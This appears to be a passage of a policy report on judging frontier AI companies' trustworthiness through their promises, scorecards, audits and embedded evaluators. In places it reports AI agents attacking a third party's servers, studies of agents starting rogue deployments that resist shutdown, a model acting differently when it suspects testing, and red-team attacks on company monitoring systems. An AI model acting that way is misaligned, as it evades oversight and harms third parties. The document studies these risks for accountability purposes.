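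The June proposal had more on punishment. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it included civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. It would also have rated and assigned evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei added in November that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter.

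None of this is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but one policy scholar told Stanton that Trump would veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. An assessor today should not credit an actor with oversight that its chief executive merely supports.

### Whether a company leader should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei having so much influence over the rules. He was responding to an earlier essay by Amodei in September, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and, in Karpf's view, winning the AI race. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, would require rivals to adopt practices it already follows, and could change whenever they hindered the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators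 to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines.

The November essay calls for legal requirements and says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. A government that could block internal training could also block Anthropic's, and Anthropic's strongest models are internal, so it is hard to see every principle as self-serving.

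Karpf's suspicion applies better to the fifth principle, because its effect on competition depends on details that Amodei has not settled. If the law limited only the most advanced model, followers could catch up and the leader would bear most of the burden. If it limited every company to the same rate of progress, the law would keep the leader ahead. Someone other than the leader should choose between these versions. Karpf also repeats a point from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm, which would not require the industry's help in writing a new law.

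### A citizens' assembly as a witness

If neither companies nor governments can be trusted to set the pace of frontier AI alone, ordinary people might be trusted to set it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

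The argument starts from a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Suppose six companies each value the slowdown at four times a lead, and a company that slows down while any other races gets nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all five others will too. If they decide independently, it must think each of them is at least 76% likely to slow down. If each is 70% likely, the chance that all five will is only 17% and the company should race, but at 90% each, the chance is 59% and it should slow down.

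So better information about rivals could change the outcome without anyone using force. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can supply some of this information, but that evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government. A witness whom all sides trust might reassure it. However, the stag hunt model assumes that everyone prefers the stag, which here means a safe world they share. If one company would rather dominate than share a safe world, its rivals are right not to be reassured.

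Speed is the main problem. France's 150-person climate convention took seven long weekends, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. Even on consecutive weekends, it would have lasted about as long as the median lead at the frontier, and a global assembly would also have to work in dozens of languages. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepted in August that there might not be time for a full global process, which would need a few years. The essay suggests three stages instead. AI systems would first consult huge numbers of people and produce a draft within months. People would then deliberate with each other online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could replace the earlier drafts.

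The quickest stage is the least independent, because it would run on the companies' own models. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of 25 such models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that no court could enforce the final one.

Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticized an earlier OpenAI consultation for being non-binding and avoiding questions that affect profits, such as who decides on releases. Landemore, who advised on it, also thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* favors focusing on enduring groups of citizens over randomly chosen ones who meet for a limited time. A political party or a union can still respond if a company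 breaks its word a year later, when a temporary assembly would already have disbanded.

A citizens' assembly with a more modest role would avoid much of the speed problem. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poor at diagnosing technical incidents but good at deciding how much risk a society should accept. They could set limits on emergency action in advance, leave decisions during the emergency to experts and officials, and judge afterwards whether officials had respected those limits.

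### Whether protecting everyone requires their consent

An actor that uses a decisive capability to protect the world puts everyone at risk, including people who never chose it and can't vote it out. This is a strong reason to ask for their consent. But a careless AI project also endangers people without their consent, so leaving that project alone doesn't solve the problem.

Consent from everyone is impossible, since it would give a veto to whoever was building the dangerous AI. Even consent from every government is unrealistic. If each of the 193 United Nations members were independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would agree would be 14%. People usually accept a fair procedure instead, such as a vote in a legislature, even when they lose. But a vote in the US Congress gives Nigerians and Indonesians no say, although a failed attempt to stop a rogue AI could harm them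 as much as it could harm Americans.

Emergency medicine offers one model for acting without explicit consent. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient if waiting would be dangerous and the patient would probably agree. The doctor should do only what is urgent, must respect any earlier refusal, and must ask for consent to further treatment once the patient wakes up. An actor stopping an engineered pandemic might meet these conditions. The actor would not meet them if it kept running the world's computers afterwards, or attacked a project that most of the world's governments had said should be left alone. The analogy is weaker for AI because nearly all patients want to live, while people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is.

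Getting people's consent in advance is better than guessing what they would want. A legislature could define the emergency, the permitted actions and the date on which the authority ends. The US War Powers Resolution is a rough precedent. It requires a president who sends forces into combat to tell Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them within 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves. Presidents have often evaded it, which suggests that someone other than the actor should be able to stop the operation when the authority expires.

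The same problem arises when the actor is a government, and SB 53 doesn't help because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI, roughly as the Senate approves senior officials. If AI replaced soldiers and civil servants, they could no longer restrain a president, and congressional approval would make up for some of that loss.

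Approval after the fact can be enough for a reversible act, like briefly disconnecting a data center. It is nearly worthless for a permanent one, because legislators who disapproved could not restore what the actor had destroyed, and they might be afraid to vote no if the actor had a decisive capability.

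## Weighing stated intentions against the record

When no law binds an actor, outsiders have to rely partly on its promises. Frontier AI companies have made many promises since 2018, and some are now old enough to check.

### How much a promise should count

A promise is evidence of trustworthiness only if untrustworthy actors are less likely to make it. Suppose an assessor is 30% confident that a company is trustworthy, and the company then pledges to put safety first. If 95% of trustworthy companies would make that pledge, and so would 90% of untrustworthy ones, the assessor's confidence should rise only to 31%:

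(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.31.

Suppose the company also does something expensive, such as delaying a profitable product to fix a safety problem. If 80% of trustworthy companies would do that but only 40% of untrustworthy ones would, confidence that the company is trustworthy rises from 31% to 47.5%. The act doubles the odds, while the pledge multiplies them by about 1.06, so it would take 13 independent pledges to match the act. Raising confidence from 31% to above 90% would take five such acts in total.

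Refusing an easy pledge is more informative than making it. With the same numbers, 5% of trustworthy companies would refuse, compared with 10% of untrustworthy ones, so a refusal would lower the assessor's confidence from 30% to 18%.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. It describes four kinds:

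| Kind of signal | When the actor pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building expensive testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Accounting for how it uses the chips in its data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

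An assessor should also require that the signal be a greater sacrifice for an untrustworthy actor than for a trustworthy one. A testing facility costs the same whoever builds it, and a rich company with bad intentions could easily afford one. Giving a regulator the means to switch off the company's models is a better signal, because a company that planned to abuse them would have much more to lose.

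### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

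OpenAI never said who would judge whether another project was safety-conscious, or how close it was to building AGI. Presumably OpenAI would, although its staff and investors would lose the most if the project qualified. If Anthropic asked for help today, OpenAI could dispute Anthropic's values, safety or forecast, and nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word.

OpenAI also risked little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with little business to give up. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth about $800 billion, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026).

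OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 did not clearly preserve its promise to assist a rival. The restructuring ties safety decisions to the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity, but a director could interpret that mission as a reason to keep competing. OpenAI does not seem to have said what the restructuring meant for the promise.

OpenAI then published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais found that they don't mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) noted a shift from long-term safety toward the distribution of power and wealth, and suggested OpenAI might be responding to political pressure.

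There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise to help another project finish first. Altman wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring". Helping one project finish first could give it that kind of power. But OpenAI did not explain this in the principles, even though it pledged there to be transparent about when and how they might change.

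OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the Charter, but in a public policy agenda in June, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work and linked to the April document. An assessor should treat the promise as lapsed unless OpenAI reaffirms it.

OpenAI's changes to its mission statement attracted more attention than the lost promise, but they are weaker evidence. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the company's tax filings. In the filing released in November 2025, OpenAI dropped the phrases "safely benefits humanity" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, took this as a sign that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety, and warned that the boards would be harder to hold accountable. OpenAI said the new words served the same goal.

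The new wording of OpenAI's mission is almost the same as that in its 2018 Charter, which also omitted "safely". OpenAI had been using two versions. Dropping the phrase about financial return is more significant, because the phrase described a constraint the company had outgrown.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mostly of commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most important consequence, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the safeguards.

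By July 2026 the policy had reached its ninth version. Anthropic keeps a public history of the changes, and these are the main ones up to April 2026:

| Version | What Anthropic tightened or clarified | What it loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Better tracking of its own compliance | Tests of dangerous capabilities every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for AI that could help states develop weapons | |
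| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases | The commitment to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |

Anthropic admitted some lapses under the first version. It finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were small failures, and most companies would not have published them. Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by doubling the interval between tests, so that its staff would not have to rush.

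The May 2025 change to the security standard's treatment of insiders looks worse, even though Anthropic called it minor, because Anthropic first activated the safeguard level that included the standard that same month. A company that narrows a standard just as it takes effect may be adjusting its promise to fit what it can already do.

Version 3.0 was the largest change. Besides the difficulty of providing the strongest safeguards alone, Anthropic gave two main reasons for it:

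- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies gave unclear results and took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
- The US government had done little about AI safety and was more interested in competitiveness.

Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favor, because outsiders would have had trouble noticing such a change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards.

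According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave another, blunter explanation, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. The person who led the policy's rewrite answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same person accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replying to that post on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as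 depending on what other companies did.

### The threshold arrives

Less than nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its most important thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in a stock market filing of November 10. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

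Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached the next level without the required safeguards. The company now said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The episode does support Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant METR researchers leaned against that view. A rule that requires a company to stop at exactly 2 is hard to enforce if experts with the same data can't agree whether the company has reached it.

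*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic thus chose to do something close to what it had stopped promising to do, which is good evidence about its intentions at the time. But the old policy required a pause to last until the safeguards were ready, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

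### Telling a revision from a broken promise

An actor that never revised a policy would sometimes have to follow one that it knew was bad. An assessor therefore needs a way to tell a justified revision from a broken promise, and a few questions help:

| Question | Anthropic's commitment to pause | OpenAI's promise to assist a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Did the actor say in advance that it might change the promise? | Yes, but many people got a different impression | Not in the Charter |
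| Did it announce the change? | Yes | No, it left the promise out of a new document |
| Did it give reasons? | Yes, at length | Not in that document |
| Did it replace the promise with something that serves the same purpose? | Partly, with reports, goals and outside review | Partly, with a general statement about working with others |
| Did it act before the promise came due? | Yes, by several months | Probably, but the trigger was too vague to be sure |

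Judged by these answers, Anthropic revised its promise and OpenAI abandoned one. An assessor should also ask whether the reasons were new. Anthropic could not easily have known in 2023 how hard it would be to measure dangerous capabilities. But it could certainly have foreseen that competitors would keep going, since a company with no competitors hardly needs a commitment to pause, so that reason excuses the revision much less.

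The assessor can update the earlier calculation when a company revises or drops a promise. Suppose the company judged 47.5% likely to be trustworthy openly revises a costly promise. If 20% of trustworthy companies and 40% of untrustworthy ones would do the same in its position, the probability that it is trustworthy falls back to 31%, which cancels the increase from its earlier costly act. If the company instead dropped the promise without explanation, and only 5% of trustworthy companies but 30% of untrustworthy ones would do that, the probability would fall to 13%.

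### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to its actions rather than its promises. He wrote in his November essay that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He had listed nine examples in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI.

Several of them were clearly expensive, but most also have an explanation that doesn't require good intentions:

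| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Why a less trustworthy company might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Held back its Mythos models from general release for about four months | Part of its lead | To avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks |
| Filtered biology requests very strictly | Customers, some of whom rivals tried to win over | To avoid blame for a biological attack |
| Supported California's SB 53 | Political goodwill, when AI regulation was unpopular | To impose on rivals what it already did |
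| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Revenue | To please Washington and make its models harder to copy |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A great deal of money | To improve its reputation before listing its shares |

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the Mythos delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is probably the best example in the table, because many companies would fear the blame for cyberattacks, but few would give up months of lead when leads typically last weeks. Other examples include support for export controls and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

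*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents Calvin's own list alongside Amodei's. Calvin's list includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and version 3 of the scaling policy. Calvin also objected to a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a configuration problem. Anthropic later walked back that description. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

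Neither list is a fair sample, because each man chose examples that suited his argument. An assessor should instead try to find every recent occasion when safety and profit conflicted, and count how often the actor chose safety. Choosing safety nine times would be impressive if there were twelve such occasions, but not if there were a hundred.

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy makes this count harder. In it, a company at the frontier shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He believes this works best if that company is in the lead. If so, nearly anything that makes Anthropic richer can also count as good for safety. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. One way to test this is to ask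 its leaders which profitable things they would refuse to do even if refusing meant losing the lead, and then watch whether they do those things anyway.

The six-week training delay in November is a better signal than most of the nine because it is nearly as long as the median lead at the frontier. But OpenAI announced a similar delay to its own next flagship model a few hours later, so neither company gave the other much of an advantage. This makes the delay weaker evidence about either company's character, although it is better for everyone's safety that both slowed down than if only one had.

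OpenAI had also promised to slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported the pledge on September 23, so OpenAI took about ten weeks to announce a first step. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, reported that OpenAI had also ruled out listing its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. Postponing a listing is expensive, but OpenAI might have had trouble selling its shares anyway, because its agents had attacked a third party's servers in July.

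### Scoring many promises at once

Following one promise for years takes a lot of work, so some researchers score many companies against the same checklist. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

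| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores are too low to produce that.)

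Like the grades in the AI Safety Index, these scores depend heavily on what companies disclosed. Companies could also score well without doing anything. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that did not make audio or image models got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions undermined those steps.

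An assessor can learn more from the individual indicators than from the totals. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising, so that indicator doesn't help identify trustworthy companies. Only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. OpenAI did not, although it came first overall and this indicator matters a great deal for controlling a dangerous model.

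Later trackers, such as the September review of OpenAI's 20 concessions to the attorneys general, follow promises with some legal force. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website, graded the company a month later, on the first anniversary of the agreement. It judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. For example, OpenAI named the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the required second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. The website dismissed this as public relations, which seems a little harsh, since the agreement didn't require a well-known safety researcher.

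OpenAI met a specific requirement that had a deadline and an attorney general who could enforce it, but it let lapse a vague promise in its Charter that had neither. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal, say what evidence would show that a company had met it, and let the public check.

Anthropic's public safety goals have some of these features. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result, and describes all such goals as nonbinding.

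### When a good record stops being a guide

A company's record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence that it will keep a hard one, and past promises were usually easier to keep. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce its 2025 safeguards "at reasonable costs". It kept the easier part of its policy and dropped the part that could have stopped it from training new models.

Pressure also grows with success. OpenAI made its promise to assist a rival when it had few investors to disappoint, and dropped it when hundreds of billions of dollars depended on competing. An assessor should estimate how much an actor would have to sacrifice to keep a promise when it comes due, and give the promise little weight if the actor has never sacrificed close to that much.

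Leaders can also leave, and their successors may not share their intentions. A promise is more likely to survive a change of leader if the company has written it into a contract or its articles of incorporation than if it appears only in an essay by the chief executive, which a successor can ignore.

The hardest actor to judge is one that behaves well only until it no longer needs to. Suppose an assessor thinks an actor is equally likely to be trustworthy, careless or an opportunist of this kind. A trustworthy actor keeps each promise 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. The opportunist also keeps 95%, because it still needs people's trust. After the actor has kept ten promises in a row, the chance that it is careless has fallen from 33% to 2%. But it is still as likely to be an opportunist as to be trustworthy, at 49% each, and further kept promises will not help the assessor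 tell the two apart.

Most of the costly signals that CSET describes do not solve this problem, because they depend on penalties for backing down that the holder of a decisive capability might never face. The best evidence against opportunism is an act that would make it harder for the actor to misuse its power later, such as supporting a law that lets the government stop its training runs.

Even then, an assessor should read the details. Amodei's November principles call for such a law, but Calvin thought Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, set an enormously high bar for the government to block anything. The November version would be a much better signal if Anthropic still supports it when Congress starts negotiating the wording.

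## How outsiders can check any of this

Most of what an assessor needs to know about an actor is in records that the actor controls. Outsiders have six main ways to get this information, listed here roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Method | What outsiders see | Properties it can test | How an actor could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents and scorecards | What the actor publishes | Stated intentions, track record, accountability | Publish the good news and leave out the rest |
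| Reviews of company reports | The actor's argument and some private evidence | Alignment competence | Choose which evidence to show |
| Audits | Records, systems and staff, for a set period | Security, internal governance, alignment competence | Behave well during the audit, or keep a project outside its scope |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work from the inside | Alignment competence, security, some internal governance | Steer them away from a project, or end the arrangement |
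| Insiders who speak out | Whatever their jobs show them | Internal governance, security, real intentions | Confine secrets to loyal staff |
| Verification between states | Chips, data centers and electricity use | Whether a state is keeping an agreement | Build a data center that nobody knows about |

### Public documents and scorecards

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded each company against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives the results:

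| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
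| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades take no account of the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Removing the information-sharing domain, which has ten of the index's 37 indicators, makes little difference to the results, although a common objection is that the index rewards disclosure more than safety. If you convert the published letter grades to points and average the domains equally, Anthropic's average falls from 2.55 to 2.40 without that domain, and all nine companies stay in the same order. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

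The objection is stronger when applied to every domain, because secrecy can lower a company's grade in all of them. An F may therefore mean that the company is careless or that it publishes almost nothing. Either is a good reason not to give it a decisive capability, but only carelessness would be a reason to think its models are dangerous.

Scorecards are most useful for finding out what a company lacks, because companies gain nothing by inventing weaknesses. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

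Favorable statements deserve more suspicion, even when they are literally true. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2, the threshold in the company's own policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version expressed less certainty and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version did not see the most important uncertainty.

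### Reviews of a company's own report

A reviewer with access to private evidence can notice when a report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report had not shown it.

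Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

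METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes the planned changes into account, but METR recommends its original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. So the review seems to have made the report more accurate, but its criticisms were about evidence and reasoning, and correcting those does not make a model any safer.

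A review like this tests whether a company reasons carefully about its AI, which is part of alignment competence. The company can easily mislead reviewers because it makes the argument and supplies most of the evidence. If it lied about how it had trained a model, they might never find out.

Outsiders can avoid some of this dependence by testing the model themselves, but the model may notice that it is being tested. In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. The model also wrote much more often that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". The more frequent mentions of testing reduced Apollo's confidence in the good result.

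Testing only finished models also misses what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further by assessing companies rather than particular models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

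METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed that the concern was realistic.

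METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could become public, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could remove or anonymize any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions, and said that the report noted every important omission.

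METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the process. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and set a high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs to stay on good terms with AI companies. It let any company withdraw without its participation becoming public.

That last rule could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of an alarming result, and half of the companies that get one quietly withdraw. Only about 11% of the published results would then be alarming. An assessor should ask every actor whether it has ever withdrawn from an outside assessment.

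Attacking a company's safeguards gives firmer evidence than reading about them. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes two such exercises in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The attackers found new vulnerabilities both times. A company can't explain away a successful attack, though it can choose which systems outsiders may attack.

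### What a real audit would add

METR has been careful about calling its work auditing, and its early statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denied that it had claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. An auditor would check a company against a standard that someone else had set, and tell readers how thorough the check was.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels for comparing how thorough audits are. They range from AAL-1, a limited audit of one system, to AAL-4, continuous checks that account for possible deception. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. METR's exercise in the spring covered whole companies, but it had a one-month window and relied on their cooperation, so it gave assurance nearer the bottom of the scale.

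The difference greatly affects the chance of catching abuse. If an executive misused an AI for one week at a random time of year, a four-week annual audit would overlap with the abuse only about 10% of the time, and an executive who knew the dates could avoid any overlap. The auditor would then have to look for traces in logs that the executive might have been able to edit. A decisive capability therefore calls for the top level, while a company that only looks for software flaws could reasonably start at the bottom.

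Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of companies paying their own auditors, and the alternatives. Paying for audits is already a practical problem. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI seeming safe. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

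### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had this access and used Anthropic's equipment and workspace.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of its models.

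| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Six people from Apollo for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and staff from METR and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee sees | Material agreed for each project, such as training checkpoints, test results and monitoring records |
| What they may publish | Their risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own reports, but nothing from Transluce about internal-only models |
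| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who pays | METR takes no money but gets free use of the models | Transluce takes no money, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law requires the access | The pilots expire, and no law requires OpenAI to renew them |

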